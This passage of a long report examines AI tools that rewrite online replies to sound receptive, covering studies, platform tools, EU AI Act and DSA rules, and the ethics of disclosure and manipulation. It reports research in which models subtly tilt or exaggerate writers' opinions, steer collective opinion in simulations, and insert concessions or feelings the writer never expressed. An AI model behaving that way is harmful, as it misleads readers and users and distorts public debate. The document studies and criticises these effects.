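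The writing sessions support this account. When the tool had suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in a person's essay were about four times as high. They were still 1.65 times as high when only the words people had typed themselves were counted. This is a correlation, and the tool based its suggestions on what people had already written, so some of them may have written about that topic anyway. But people randomly assigned to a positive tool also wrote about different topics from those assigned to a critical one.

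A tool that rewrites only finished drafts, like the one in the gun-regulation chats, interferes less with this process. It could still influence the writer's next message, especially if the rewrite included a concession that the writer then felt bound to defend. Drafting tools like the one Huq and colleagues tested are closer to the one in *Reactive Writers*.

Writers notice when a text doesn't sound like them. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 550 people were asked to answer posts that cast doubt on vaccines. Some wrote alone, some wrote with AI from the start, and others drafted a reply and then rewrote it with AI's help. All rated their own replies on seven-point scales.

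| Writer's rating of their own reply | Wrote alone | Rewrote with AI |
|---|---|---|
| It would be effective | 5.69 | 6.16 |
| It sounded like them | 6.28 | 5.74 |
| It expressed their real thoughts | 6.35 | 6.18 (not significantly different) |

Only the group that wrote with an open-ended chatbot from the start felt that their replies expressed their real thoughts significantly less well. This is another reason to have people write a draft before the AI does anything. But writers' judgements alone can't show that a rewrite is faithful. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study often said that the AI had expressed their opinion better, while readers thought the AI made the writers sound more extreme.

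In the trial by Li and colleagues, the groups with AI help were no more willing to publish their replies to misleading posts than the people who wrote alone. Li and colleagues still describe AI help as a way to encourage more people to answer such posts, because writers who thought their replies effective were more willing to publish them. The writers also rated the effectiveness of their own replies, so the trial doesn't establish that the replies would have worked better on people with doubts about vaccines.

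### The loss of variety

If many people use the same few models, their writing may also become more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT, then measuring how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text. Rewriting reduced this variance by 21 to 50 percent where the change was statistically significant. The largest reduction came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit posts. There were exceptions. For example, the variance increased, though not significantly, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific papers.

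Sourati and colleagues also found that variety fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, so the controlled rewriting is better evidence. The rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to the originals according to the researchers' embedding scores, but the tests by Pauli and colleagues showed that such scores are a weak check.

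Rewriting also weakened clues about who had written a text. Programs trained to predict traits such as age, personality and party from people's writing became less accurate after a model had polished it. They also made systematic errors, such as labelling Republican writers as Democrats more often. Readers may not form the same impression as a program, but a Republican might reasonably object to a tool that makes their writing resemble a Democrat's. A writer who wanted to stay anonymous, however, might welcome the loss of these clues.

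A receptive rewriter could make replies even more alike, because it uses a small stock of phrases to acknowledge and hedge. Readers take "I understand" as a sign that someone has listened partly because not everybody bothers to write it. If a platform added it to most replies, readers would learn to ignore it, even when a person had written it sincerely. Isley and colleagues' instruction to vary the opening would reduce repetition, but readers still couldn't tell which acknowledgements were the writer's own.

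### When readers suspect or learn of AI help

Readers usually can't tell that a model has edited a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 regular LinkedIn users each rated one human-written post and three that a model had altered. They found the altered posts about as trustworthy as the human-written ones. Afterwards, they judged whether AI had been involved and were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. When unsure, they tended to assume that a person had written the post unaided.

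When the model was given more detailed instructions, readers trusted its posts more but also found it easier to tell that AI had altered them. The instruction that raised trust most told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original, and readers had no way of knowing that the idea wasn't the writer's. They could also mistake a concession invented by the model for the writer's own.

These readers had no reason to be suspicious until the researchers asked them about AI. Even mistaken suspicion can be harmful. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although humans had written all the profiles. According to the research summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers lose trust when they believe that some texts come from AI and others don't. A public thread where only some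 people use a rewriter fits this description, so someone who wrote a considerate reply themselves could lose credit for it.

That summary also describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. But Joos and colleagues cite a large 2024 experiment in which labelling texts as AI-generated did not significantly affect how credible people found them.

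For receptive replies, readers' impression of the writer's attitude matters more than whether they find the text credible. Earlier studies, including one by Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) on extended conversations, found that people saw senders of friendly messages as less warm when they knew AI had helped. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested a possible reason, which is that people may treat the message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like rather than see AI use as a sign of coldness.

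In their first study, 119 people read an imagined message from a friend called John, who either apologised for a failed event or blamed the reader for it. Some saw a note that AI had helped to write parts of the message. They rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write this way, and the researchers calculated:

score = likelihood for a warm person / (likelihood for a warm person + likelihood for a cold person)

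A score of 0.5 means that the message is no evidence of which kind of person John is. An apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it, so the note removed all of the apology's value as evidence of warmth. The score for blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but this smaller change was not statistically significant.

In the second study, 280 people rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. This study added messages in which he thanked the reader or boasted.

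| John's message | Without the AI note | With the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 (not significantly different) |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 (not significantly different) |

Khadpe and colleagues state in their abstract that AI help makes someone who blames others seem less cold. Their data support only the weaker claim that a note disclosing the help didn't make blaming or boasting look worse. The note clearly reduced the credit people got for apologies and thanks. "I understand your point" serves a similar purpose in an argument, so a recipient who learned that a model had supplied it would probably give the writer much less credit.

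The writer might still be better off sending the rewrite than the original reply. John seemed warmer when he apologised with AI help (4.75) than when he blamed the reader without it (4.08). This comparison is rough because the two messages came from different imagined situations, but it is closer to the choice a rewriting tool offers than a comparison of the same apology with and without a disclosure of AI help. A better experiment would give each recipient a hostile reply, its receptive rewrite, or the rewrite with a disclosure.

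When asked why John had used AI, participants most often suggested that he needed help finding the right words, and very few thought he didn't care. But John was a friend, and the event was a neighbourhood one. People who already distrust the other political side may be quicker to decide that a considerate reply written with AI is insincere.

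## Rewriting tools in use and the rules that apply to them

### Help for the writer

In May 2023, Nextdoor announced two AI writing tools built on OpenAI's technology (Nextdoor, 2023). The first, Assistant, suggests ways to revise new posts so they are "more likely to drive positive community engagement". The second, the rewriting feature of the Kindness Reminder, is probably the closest thing to a receptive rewriter on a large platform, though it is designed to promote kindness rather than receptiveness.

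Before the launch, Nextdoor (2024) had people inside and outside the company look for faults in the feature, and it tried to make the model preserve local ways of speaking. Users could report bad rewrites, and 0.16 percent of those who saw the AI reminder gave feedback, including complaints about changed meaning and incoherence. This low figure may not show the "high satisfaction" that Nextdoor infers from it, because people who dislike a suggestion can ignore it, and about three quarters of those who saw a rewrite didn't adopt it.

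Nextdoor also reports that less than half a percent of its users produce almost 60 percent of the content it removes, mainly in comments. Whether these users accept rewrites matters more than the overall acceptance rate of 26 percent, but the company didn't include this in its announcement. The AI reminders were still in use in 2025.

According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, people used LinkedIn's tool for polishing posts for more than two years before the company withdrew it in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that LinkedIn replaced it with a proofreader meant to correct a post without changing the writer's voice. Nobody seems to have published results on how the old tool affected readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated it with other companies' models, so LinkedIn's own edits may have been more or less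 biased than the ones they measured.

### Help for the reader

*Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes the Politer, a tool that the journalist Gina Chua built in about an hour in August 2026 to turn hostile threads into neutral reports. The user gives it a thread from X, Bluesky or Threads, and Claude discards the insults, looks for the underlying arguments and writes the best version of each. Claude then sets out the main debate, with the strongest points on both sides and any interesting remarks on other subjects.

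Chua tried the Politer on about 500 comments on whether a women's basketball league could exclude two male former players who had declared themselves women in order to enter its draft. It produced a report of about 500 words, which Chua found useful and less unpleasant to read than the thread, though not all the arguments in the report were good. This is one person's impression of one thread, and Chua says the Politer isn't a real product.

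Unlike a receptive rewriter, the Politer improves people's arguments on purpose. The climate reply contains no argument, so the tool would have to leave it out or take a better case for denial from elsewhere in the thread. The reader would learn what can be said for each side, but not how well people had argued or how many had only traded insults. Someone who read only such reports might think better of their opponents than the thread justifies.

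People can also ask an ordinary chatbot to soften a text that irritates them, typically by removing the author's condescension while keeping the article's facts, analysis and general style. Often the model needs to change only a few phrases, but some of them may express the author's opinion. If an author calls a question stupid and the model changes this to old-fashioned, the rewrite softens the judgement as well as the tone. Readers who ask for this at least know that the text has changed.

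None of these tools aims at receptiveness in the researchers' sense, and only Nextdoor has published figures on how people used its tool.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out when companies and other users must reveal that AI produced or altered a text. The law firm Cobalt notes that an amending regulation that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but left this date unchanged. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so that duty now covers them too.

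The European Commission (2026) interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If the climate denier used a rewrite button built into a social media site, the site would probably be the provider, even if another company had supplied the model. If the denier pasted the reply into ChatGPT, OpenAI would be the provider.

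Providers must mark AI-generated or AI-altered text in a form that software can read, and must provide a way to detect the mark. They are exempt when the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. The European Commission lists grammar correction and minor polishing as examples of exempt editing, so edits by LinkedIn's new proofreader probably need no mark. The Commission also lists examples of changes that do need one, including rewriting that "changes style, structure and meaning". The climate rewrite adds an acknowledgement and turns an assertion into an opinion, so its provider would almost certainly have to mark it.

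The guidelines are less clear about a rewrite that changes only the tone. Under one passage, a material change that affects "meaning, style or intent" goes beyond standard editing. The example of rewriting, however, mentions changes to style, structure and meaning together. The developer of a tool that closely preserves meaning could argue from this example that no mark is necessary, but the general passage suggests that one is.

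In any case, the commenter would learn very little from a mark. The Act requires people to receive the information when they are first exposed to the text. For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes this to mean the moment when someone decides to check a text and opens a detection tool. The commenter would therefore find the mark only if they were already suspicious enough to check.

A short reply is also hard to mark. Information stored alongside a text usually disappears when someone copies the words into a comment box. A watermark in the choice of words survives copying, but software needs a fair amount of text to detect it, and the climate rewrite has only 18 words. The Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible.

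### Who would have to tell the commenter

Article 50 also requires deployers to give readers a visible notice that AI generated or altered a text, but only if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include politics, public health and environmental protection. The climate denier is a private person and has no such duty. A site that only hosts the reply isn't a deployer either, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve any marks.

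The same reply could need a label if a campaign group's press officer posted it, because it would express an opinion on an environmental question on a public page. The group could argue, however, that it was answering one person rather than informing the public.

The group could avoid the label if a person had reviewed the text and someone held editorial responsibility for it. The Commission interprets this as requiring a reviewer who knows the subject and at least checks the facts, so clicking "accept" on a suggested rewrite isn't enough. "Climate change isn't real" would fail a fact-check, but "I don't think it's real" might pass because it reports only the writer's opinion. If a model reworded the reply after the review, the exception would no longer apply.

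The table shows how these rules apply to different ways of rewriting the climate reply, assuming the change is large enough to need a mark.

| Situation | Who must add the machine-readable mark | Who must tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| The denier accepts a rewrite that the site suggests | The site | Nobody |
| The denier pastes in a rewrite from a chatbot | The chatbot's provider | Nobody |
| A press officer posts the rewrite for a campaign group | The tool's provider | Possibly the group, unless a proper human review has taken place |
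| The site replaces the reply for everyone, as Habibi and colleagues propose | The site | Possibly the site, because it decided to use the AI |
| The commenter's own software softens the reply on their screen | The software's provider | Nobody, because only the commenter sees it |
| An AI agent answers the commenter directly on the denier's behalf | The agent's provider | The provider must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents |

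Whether people must tell readers that they used AI depends mainly on who they are and why they used it, and much less on how much the text changed. A private person can send a rewrite that reverses their original reply without telling anyone, while a campaign group may have to label a modest change of tone.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will handle most enforcement. The EU's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

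### The Digital Services Act and gradual shifts of opinion

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and places heavier duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, public health, elections or civic discourse. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

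None of this obliges a platform to tell the commenter about a rewrite. The law's list of measures for reducing risk includes prominent labels on fake images, audio and video that look authentic, but it doesn't include labels on text. At most, a very large platform that offered a rewriter would have to consider the tool's effects on public debate in its risk assessment, which a smaller site wouldn't have to do.

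In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that both laws are unlikely to prevent the harm they describe, in which a model tilts many people's posts slightly towards one side. They go through the provisions that might apply:

- The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they must test for tilted edits.
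- Developers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, which the researchers understand as dangers such as illegal, false or discriminatory content spreading widely. A slightly tilted post is probably none of these.
- Stricter rules apply to AI that is intended to influence elections, but a tool for improving posts has a different purpose.
- Under the Digital Services Act, a court might not treat tilted edits as a systemic risk, because they don't seem to violate human rights and need not be false or misleading.

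The researchers accept that the position could change if someone showed that tilted edits affect how people vote or debate. They also doubt that the EU would enforce its rules against large American companies. Elsewhere, they call existing rules "powerless" without qualification. They write that the AI Act is not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 now applies.

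The European Commission's guidelines offer grounds for a partial reply, although they don't discuss the paper. They describe the largest platforms' duties as covering "actual or foreseeable negative effects" of AI-altered content on civic discourse, "including through disinformation". Under this wording, disinformation is only one way such content can do harm, and a platform can't wait for proof of harm before assessing the risk. A company that offers a rewriter to millions of people could now reasonably foresee that the tool might favour one side, since researchers have found such biases in all nine models they tested. An effect on public opinion is harder to call foreseeable, because the evidence for it comes from simulations.

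The AI Act's marking duty doesn't solve the problem, because a mark can show that AI altered a post but not which way it moved the opinion. The exception for minor changes also makes the duty weakest in the case that most concerns Tsirtsis and colleagues, where a model shifts every post very slightly. Providers and regulators judge whether a change is substantial one text at a time, so such a model may never make a substantial change. Detecting the bias requires comparing many posts before and after editing, as the researchers did, and neither law clearly requires a company to do this.

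### Rules that platforms and communities set

LinkedIn now discourages some uses of AI but doesn't forbid writing with it. When it withdrew its rewriting tool, it gave users a "Seems like AI slop" button for reporting posts. The author of a reported post receives a private notice that others found the post inauthentic or heavily dependent on AI, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*. More than a million people had clicked the button within a month, as Rogelberg reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026).

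These clicks reflect suspicions, which are often wrong. In the study by Joos and colleagues, regular LinkedIn users did no better than guessing at judging whether AI had altered a post. Some of the notices have probably gone to people who wrote every word themselves.

LinkedIn mainly targets automated comments. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, told users that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated "slop" comments a day. But he also said that using AI isn't always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. LinkedIn would therefore seem to accept a receptive rewrite that someone read and posted by hand, but not one that a program posted automatically. Withdrawing the built-in tool also doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot elsewhere and pasting in the result.

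Online communities can set stricter rules than LinkedIn or the AI Act. r/ChangeMyView forbids undisclosed AI comments, so a private person who posts a chatbot's argument there must disclose that AI wrote it, which EU law does not require. It is less clear whether the ban covers a comment that a person wrote and a model reworded. If it does, people who follow the rule may lose some of the goodwill they wanted from the rewrite, because readers give less credit for considerate wording when they know AI helped write it.

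## Ethical arguments for and against machine-written receptiveness

Most private writers can legally send a receptive rewrite without telling anyone, so whether they should is mainly an ethical question. People disagree partly about values and partly about facts that researchers could establish.

### Whether a model can say "I see your point" for someone

If a model adds "I see your point" to a reply by someone who skimmed the comment and saw no valid point in it, the reply contains a false statement about the writer's state of mind, even if the rewrite preserves the writer's position.

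The objection is much stronger against some rewrites than others, because how false the statement is depends on the phrase. The climate rewrite begins "I understand you think we need to do something about climate change", which is true of anyone who has read the comment. A writer who says "I see your point about the disasters" claims to have understood the commenter's reasons and found some merit in them.

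LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, bases its rules on a broader version of this objection. Its moderators draw on the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as its words. Readers want people who assert something in public to stake some of their reputation on it and answer follow-up questions. Two identical texts can therefore deserve different responses if different thinking produced them.

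In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators argue that readers will be wrong about what the named author believes if someone or something else produced the words. This argument doesn't rely on the essay's claim that language models have no thoughts of their own. The policy treats text that a person wrote and a model "substantially" edited as the model's output, which authors must put in a labelled block. Light editing is exempt, as are facts and arguments that authors found with a model's help but wrote up themselves.

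The moderators are particularly wary of editing because models add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and authors often don't notice. Changing "isn't real" to "I don't think it's real" is one such edit. In the discussion below the announcement, a moderator also singled out reports of inner experience, such as "I was surprised by X". The moderator argued that if a model made up the experience, editing usually can't turn the sentence back into testimony. "I see your point" also reports an inner experience, so the same argument applies to it.

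The best reply is that someone who reads the words, agrees with them and sends them has said them. Couples, for example, mean wedding vows that somebody else wrote. One LessWrong author, who dictates drafts and has Gemini turn them into prose, suggested that authors could declare that they stood by a post "as much as if I'd written it myself". A moderator answered, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and reported that even well-regarded users often got it wrong.

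Both sides accept machine-written text that its author genuinely endorses. The moderators offered to exempt authors who asked before publishing and really did endorse the text, and the essay concedes that the more a person changes a model's text, "the less my objection applies". The two sides disagree about how often people who think they endorse a text actually do. Here the moderators have some support from research on rewriting, since writers in several studies approved rewrites that had changed their opinion or made it seem more extreme.

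Endorsing the words can also help make them true. A writer who reads "You think stricter laws would save lives" before sending it has at least read a fair summary of the other person's view. LessWrong's previous guideline asked authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. At that rate, a writer would spend about 22 seconds on the 18-word climate rewrite, which is probably more thought than many people give to a reply on social media.

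The moderators also suggest a useful test, which is whether the author could answer a question such as "Why are you so confident?" without admitting that they never meant the sentence. For a receptive reply, the question would be "What did you take my point to be?" If the climate denier can answer it, "I see your point" is close enough to the truth, even if a model chose the words.

### What an acknowledgement is worth when it costs nothing

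Even if every writer who used a rewriter were sincere, readers would lose a sign of who had read their comments carefully. Acknowledging another person's view normally takes effort, because a writer has to read a comment to restate it accurately. When a language model can supply the acknowledgement, attentive and inattentive writers send the same words. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people treat unassisted messages as a more "honest signal" of what the sender is like. A LessWrong commenter similarly described writing in general as "a proof-of-work that LLM use radically reduces, if not destroys".

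One counterargument is that people have always used considerate phrases that take almost no effort. Nobody takes "Dear" at the top of a letter as a sign of affection, yet leaving it out can seem rude. "I understand your point" could become a similar convention and still keep arguments calm. The chatbot experiments support this to some extent. A receptive chatbot left people warmer towards opponents than a blunt one did, even though they knew that no human had made an effort to understand them.

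An exchange may therefore stay calmer even if receptive wording no longer shows that the writer is listening, but readers who want to know whether the writer is listening will be worse off. The choice depends on which matters more in a given setting. Two strangers who will never meet again may only need a calm exchange, whereas somebody deciding whether to work with an opponent needs to know whether the opponent listens.

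Moderators need this knowledge too. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) reports interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 communities. Their idea of good discussion largely matched the standard theory of deliberation, in which participants should be civil and rational. But they departed from its principle of equality by giving priority to excluding people who act in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to correct their rule violations.

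Goddard (2024), in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, likewise found that moderators cared less about a breach of the rules than about the intention behind it. Moderators use warnings partly to discover that intention. Someone who apologises and rewords a comment was probably just careless or angry, while someone who carries on probably means to disrupt the discussion.

Moderators look for better behaviour after a warning as evidence of good faith. A rewriter would make this test less informative, because a troll could accept the suggested rewording after every warning and look like someone who had learned from it. If moderators offered the rewrites themselves, as Kambhatla and colleagues propose, they would be supplying the behaviour they were testing for.

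However, a rewriter can't hide bad faith completely. Readers can still see when someone ignores every answer and repeats the same claim, even if each post is courteous. Moderators could judge people by their behavior over a whole thread instead of by their tone, but this takes longer, and moderators are already busy. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), who helps to moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer history questions, describes keeping AI-generated text out of such communities as grueling work. She cites an estimate that AI generates about 5 percent of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia but perhaps 40 percent on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference.

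Gilbert worries mainly that machine-written content will stop people from connecting with one another. A rewritten reply is a mild case, because a person still holds the opinion it expresses. Kambhatla and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that writers could learn to be receptive from a tool's suggestions, even those they reject. If so, readers could again learn something about the writers from their later, unaided comments. Nobody has shown that this happens, and people who had talked to a receptive chatbot wrote no more receptively than others when they then discussed a new topic with a human opponent.

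### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. On one plausible account, manipulating people means influencing them by causing a mistake, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, or a failure to notice something important. Persuading them, by contrast, means giving them reasons and letting them judge. On a rival account, influence is manipulative if the person exerting it hides it. The two accounts often agree, but they lead to different conclusions about receptive rewriting.

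A writer might think carefully about an opponent's comment, fail to find a kind way to answer it, and use a model's wording instead. If the opponent concludes that the writer listened, that conclusion is true, so on the first account the writer hasn't manipulated the opponent, even though the opponent doesn't know about the model. The rival account seems too strict, because by its standard this writer has done wrong, and so has someone who asks a friend to look over a difficult letter.

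Suppose the climate denier has no interest in the commenter's reasons and sends "I see your point" only to get a friendlier hearing. The commenter forms a false belief about the denier and becomes more generous as a result. Both accounts count this as manipulation, even though the argument about climate change is the same as before.

Many real cases will fall between these two. A hurried writer who clicks "accept" without thinking about what the words imply is careless rather than manipulative. The company that built the tool is in a different position if it designed the tool to give an impression of listening and did nothing to check whether anyone had listened.

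On the rival account, disclosing the use of a model would remove the objection, because the influence would no longer be hidden. On the first account, disclosure helps only if it corrects the reader's mistake, and it seems to do so only in part. In experiments by Khadpe and colleagues, a note about AI help made the sender of an apology seem less warm, but readers most often assumed that the sender had needed help finding the words. A reader who learned that the denier had used a model might therefore stop believing that the denier had listened, but wrongly conclude that the denier cared and was bad at expressing it.

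Disclosure could also help researchers learn how a rewrite influences people. Khadpe and colleagues cite studies in which people found arguments just as persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, although they trusted the AI less than a human source. A note about AI help should make little difference if a receptive reply persuades through its reasons, but it should weaken the effect if the reply works by making the writer look considerate. An effect that survives disclosure may still be ethically objectionable, because flattery can work on people who know they are being flattered.

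### False and extreme claims in considerate language

Writers can use the techniques of receptiveness whether or not they are right. A prompt that softens a scientist's reply to a climate denier will also soften the denier's reply, and could do the same for someone recruiting for an extremist group. For the recruiter, "I understand why you're worried about your neighbourhood" is a more promising opening than an insult about immigrants.

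Rudeness currently gives people some accidental protection, because readers tend to think less of a hostile writer's reasoning and software that looks for toxic language can catch a hostile post. A courteous version of the same claim may escape both the distrust and the software. Kambhatla and colleagues say they don't intend anyone to treat an offensive rewrite as harmless just because it uses one of their strategies, but a site that filters comments by tone would do that. Isley and colleagues generally favour receptive language but warn that warmth and validation may be inappropriate when they reinforce false beliefs or obscure an important conclusion.

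Defenders of rewriting can answer that a considerate tone does little to change minds, so the denier would persuade few more people by using it. People who correct false claims can use the same tool and may need it more, because they want to keep the attention of readers who distrust them.

This answer is fairly convincing about opinions but less so about access to listeners. In the vaccine experiments, receptive wording made hesitant people more interested in hearing the other person's views on further topics, and the same effect would be useful to an extremist. If the first considerate reply leads to several more conversations, its effect on opinion could be much larger than a single-conversation experiment would show.

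A company could refuse to soften false or extreme claims, but it would then have to decide which claims those are. This is easy for "climate change isn't real" and much harder for most political disputes. A refusal would also leave the false claim online in its ruder form. People who think a writing tool should treat all lawful opinions alike will reject this approach, while those who put the accuracy of public debate first may accept some mistakes by the company.

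The model could avoid much of this conflict by changing how a reply treats the other person while leaving its factual claims as strong as the writer made them. The climate reply might become "You're worried about these disasters, but climate change isn't real." The denial would still be false, but onlookers could check it against the evidence.

### Who pays for civility

One argument against asking people to be calm is that they don't all have the same reasons to be angry. The political theorists Iris Young and Lynn Sanders, as summarised by Scudder (2015), argue that a rule admitting only rational argument appears neutral but favours those who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that communicate in other ways, such as through emotional speech.

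A rewriter could have the same effect even if it treated everyone identically. For example, the denier's reply might reach one person with a casual interest in the weather and another whose house has flooded. The first loses nothing by answering "I understand you don't think it's real". The second has to sound understanding towards someone who dismisses the cause of their loss, and the rewrite removes the anger that would have shown onlookers how serious the loss was. People who are content with the status quo seldom need to sound angry, so a preference for calm language tends to protect it.

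The opposing case is that civility helps people with a grievance to be heard. In the experiments on single replies, readers judged disrespectful counterarguments poorly reasoned even when they contained evidence. Until recently, people got help with tactful wording mostly from education or well-educated friends, so a free rewriter might reduce the disadvantage of people who had neither. Young and Sanders could answer that this requires the person with the grievance to adapt to the audience's prejudices.

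Argyle and colleagues judged conversations by whether people felt respected and understood, a standard they say they chose in response to concerns about overemphasising civility. This standard allows anger. The flood victim could restate the other person's view without being calm: "You think this is just bad weather. I've lost my house, and I'm furious that you won't look at why." In practice, it is harder to separate making people feel respected and understood from being polite. The most popular of the three kinds of rewording in the gun-regulation chats only made a message more polite.

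People who write more civilly can also engage less with others. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Puschmann, 2026) used a language model to classify 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive. Other users were more often uncivil and expressed more negative emotion, but they also joked more and engaged more with one another. A site that rewarded civil wording might therefore favour prominent people who respond less to others. This pattern comes from one debate on one platform, and making the ordinary users politer wouldn't necessarily make them engage less.

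The political theorist John Dryzek offers a way to judge emotional or one-sided speech without banning or excusing all of it. He distinguishes bonding rhetoric, which appeals to people who already share the speaker's outlook, from bridging rhetoric, which is meant to reach people who don't. He considers a general preference for bridging rhetoric a step in the right direction, but warns that it sometimes gives misleading results. He thinks it is better to judge rhetoric by what it contributes to the whole system of public discussion.

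A receptive rewriter favours bridging rhetoric, which addresses the other side, over bonding rhetoric, which addresses one's own, in every reply. The reply "But climate change isn't real folks!" is aimed at a friendly audience, and the rewrite drops "folks" and addresses the commenter instead. In this case that may well be an improvement. But tenants trying to organise against a bad landlord in a public thread need to recognise their shared grievance before they can negotiate, and a tool that reworded each post to acknowledge the landlord's difficulties would get in the way. Bridging can also do harm, for instance if a considerate denial of climate change reaches people whom the rude version would have put off.

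Dryzek's broader test works better for these cases, but it would be hard to apply to a single reply while someone is typing it. It might also be too permissive. An abusive post could make some people leave a discussion and still seem justified because the argument it started benefited the system as a whole. Those who left might reasonably object to being driven out for the benefit of others.

Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers could find out whether softened complaints get better or worse results than angry ones, and for whom. But even if calm complaints worked better for everyone, that would give people a reason to choose calm language without by itself entitling a platform to require it.

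### Who decides, and who is told

Whoever writes the model's instructions decides what a good reply sounds like. On a large platform, a few employees could make that decision, and their preferences would then influence millions of arguments. The uneven effect of X's guideline on posts about abortion suggests that they might not know which side their instructions favoured.

Argyle and colleagues argue that their tool did not impinge on "human agency", because writers could refuse every suggestion. The tool also did not change people's opinions on gun policy any more than an ordinary conversation did, a result the researchers call "reassuring". They propose it as a model of how to use AI without pushing a political or social agenda.

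The first half of this defence is strong for the writers, who had a real choice each time and rejected about a third of the offers. Still, the researchers had decided that all three suggestions would be gentler than the original, which reflected their own idea of a good conversation. Writers could refuse the suggestions, but they were not offered and could not request other kinds of help, such as making their argument clearer or more forceful.

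The second half is weaker. The tool did not change views on gun policy, but it did change another attitude, democratic reciprocity, as intended. Most people will approve of greater respect for opponents' right to argue. But the researchers chose this social aim for the participants, and somebody who believes that certain opponents deserve no such respect would not see it as neutral. An experiment with 1,574 people could also miss a shift in policy views that was small for each person but important across a country.

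Neither half of the defence applies to the addressees. The researchers report that all participants gave informed consent to the study, but only the person receiving suggestions saw a tutorial about them, and the researchers don't say in the main text whether the other partner was told. When addressees in the assisted chats reported feeling better understood, at least some of them were probably crediting their partner with understanding that the model had expressed.

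Whether recipients have a right to know that AI helped write a message depends partly on the relationship. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examines online discussions about using AI in romantic communication. Many users thought a message's sincerity depended on the feeling behind it rather than its phrasing. In one widely read thread, a wife had discovered that her husband used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. The top comment objected to the concealment rather than the use of ChatGPT: "It's the lying about it that would be the dealbreaker for me."

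Strangers in a political thread owe each other less than spouses do, and people don't normally mention that a friend suggested a phrase. The case for telling the reader about the model's help is stronger when the reader is likely to act on their impression of the writer, for example by agreeing to meet or sharing something private. It is also stronger when the reader asks. A writer who then denies having had help is lying, which is much harder to defend than not mentioning it.

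Telling the recipient that AI helped write a reply can also give the writer an excuse. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) summarises research in which people who had AI help felt less accountable when a conversation went wrong, and blamed the AI. Khadpe and colleagues describe earlier work in which recipients who knew that AI was involved also held senders less responsible for a bad outcome. This might prevent some quarrels. But if an AI-assisted reply insults someone or spreads a false claim, the sender should be answerable for it, and a note saying "written with AI" could suggest otherwise.

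Consent is hardest to obtain when software rewrites both people's messages. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* explores text chats in which an AI heavily changes messages without the sender's supervision, so each person reads their own version of the conversation. Both could agree in advance to use such a system, but neither could approve the particular changes because they wouldn't see them. If they later disagreed about who had promised what, they would need the original messages to settle it.

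### Safeguards and what they cost

Each of these arguments supports some way of limiting a rewriter, and each limit gives up part of what the tool is for.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest rewrites instead of replacing replies | Writers lose control of their words | The most hostile writers can refuse |
| Keep the original available | Nobody can see what the model changed | Readers may see the insult after all |
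| Add no agreement or feeling that the writer hasn't expressed | The reply makes false statements about the writer | The rewrite sounds less receptive |
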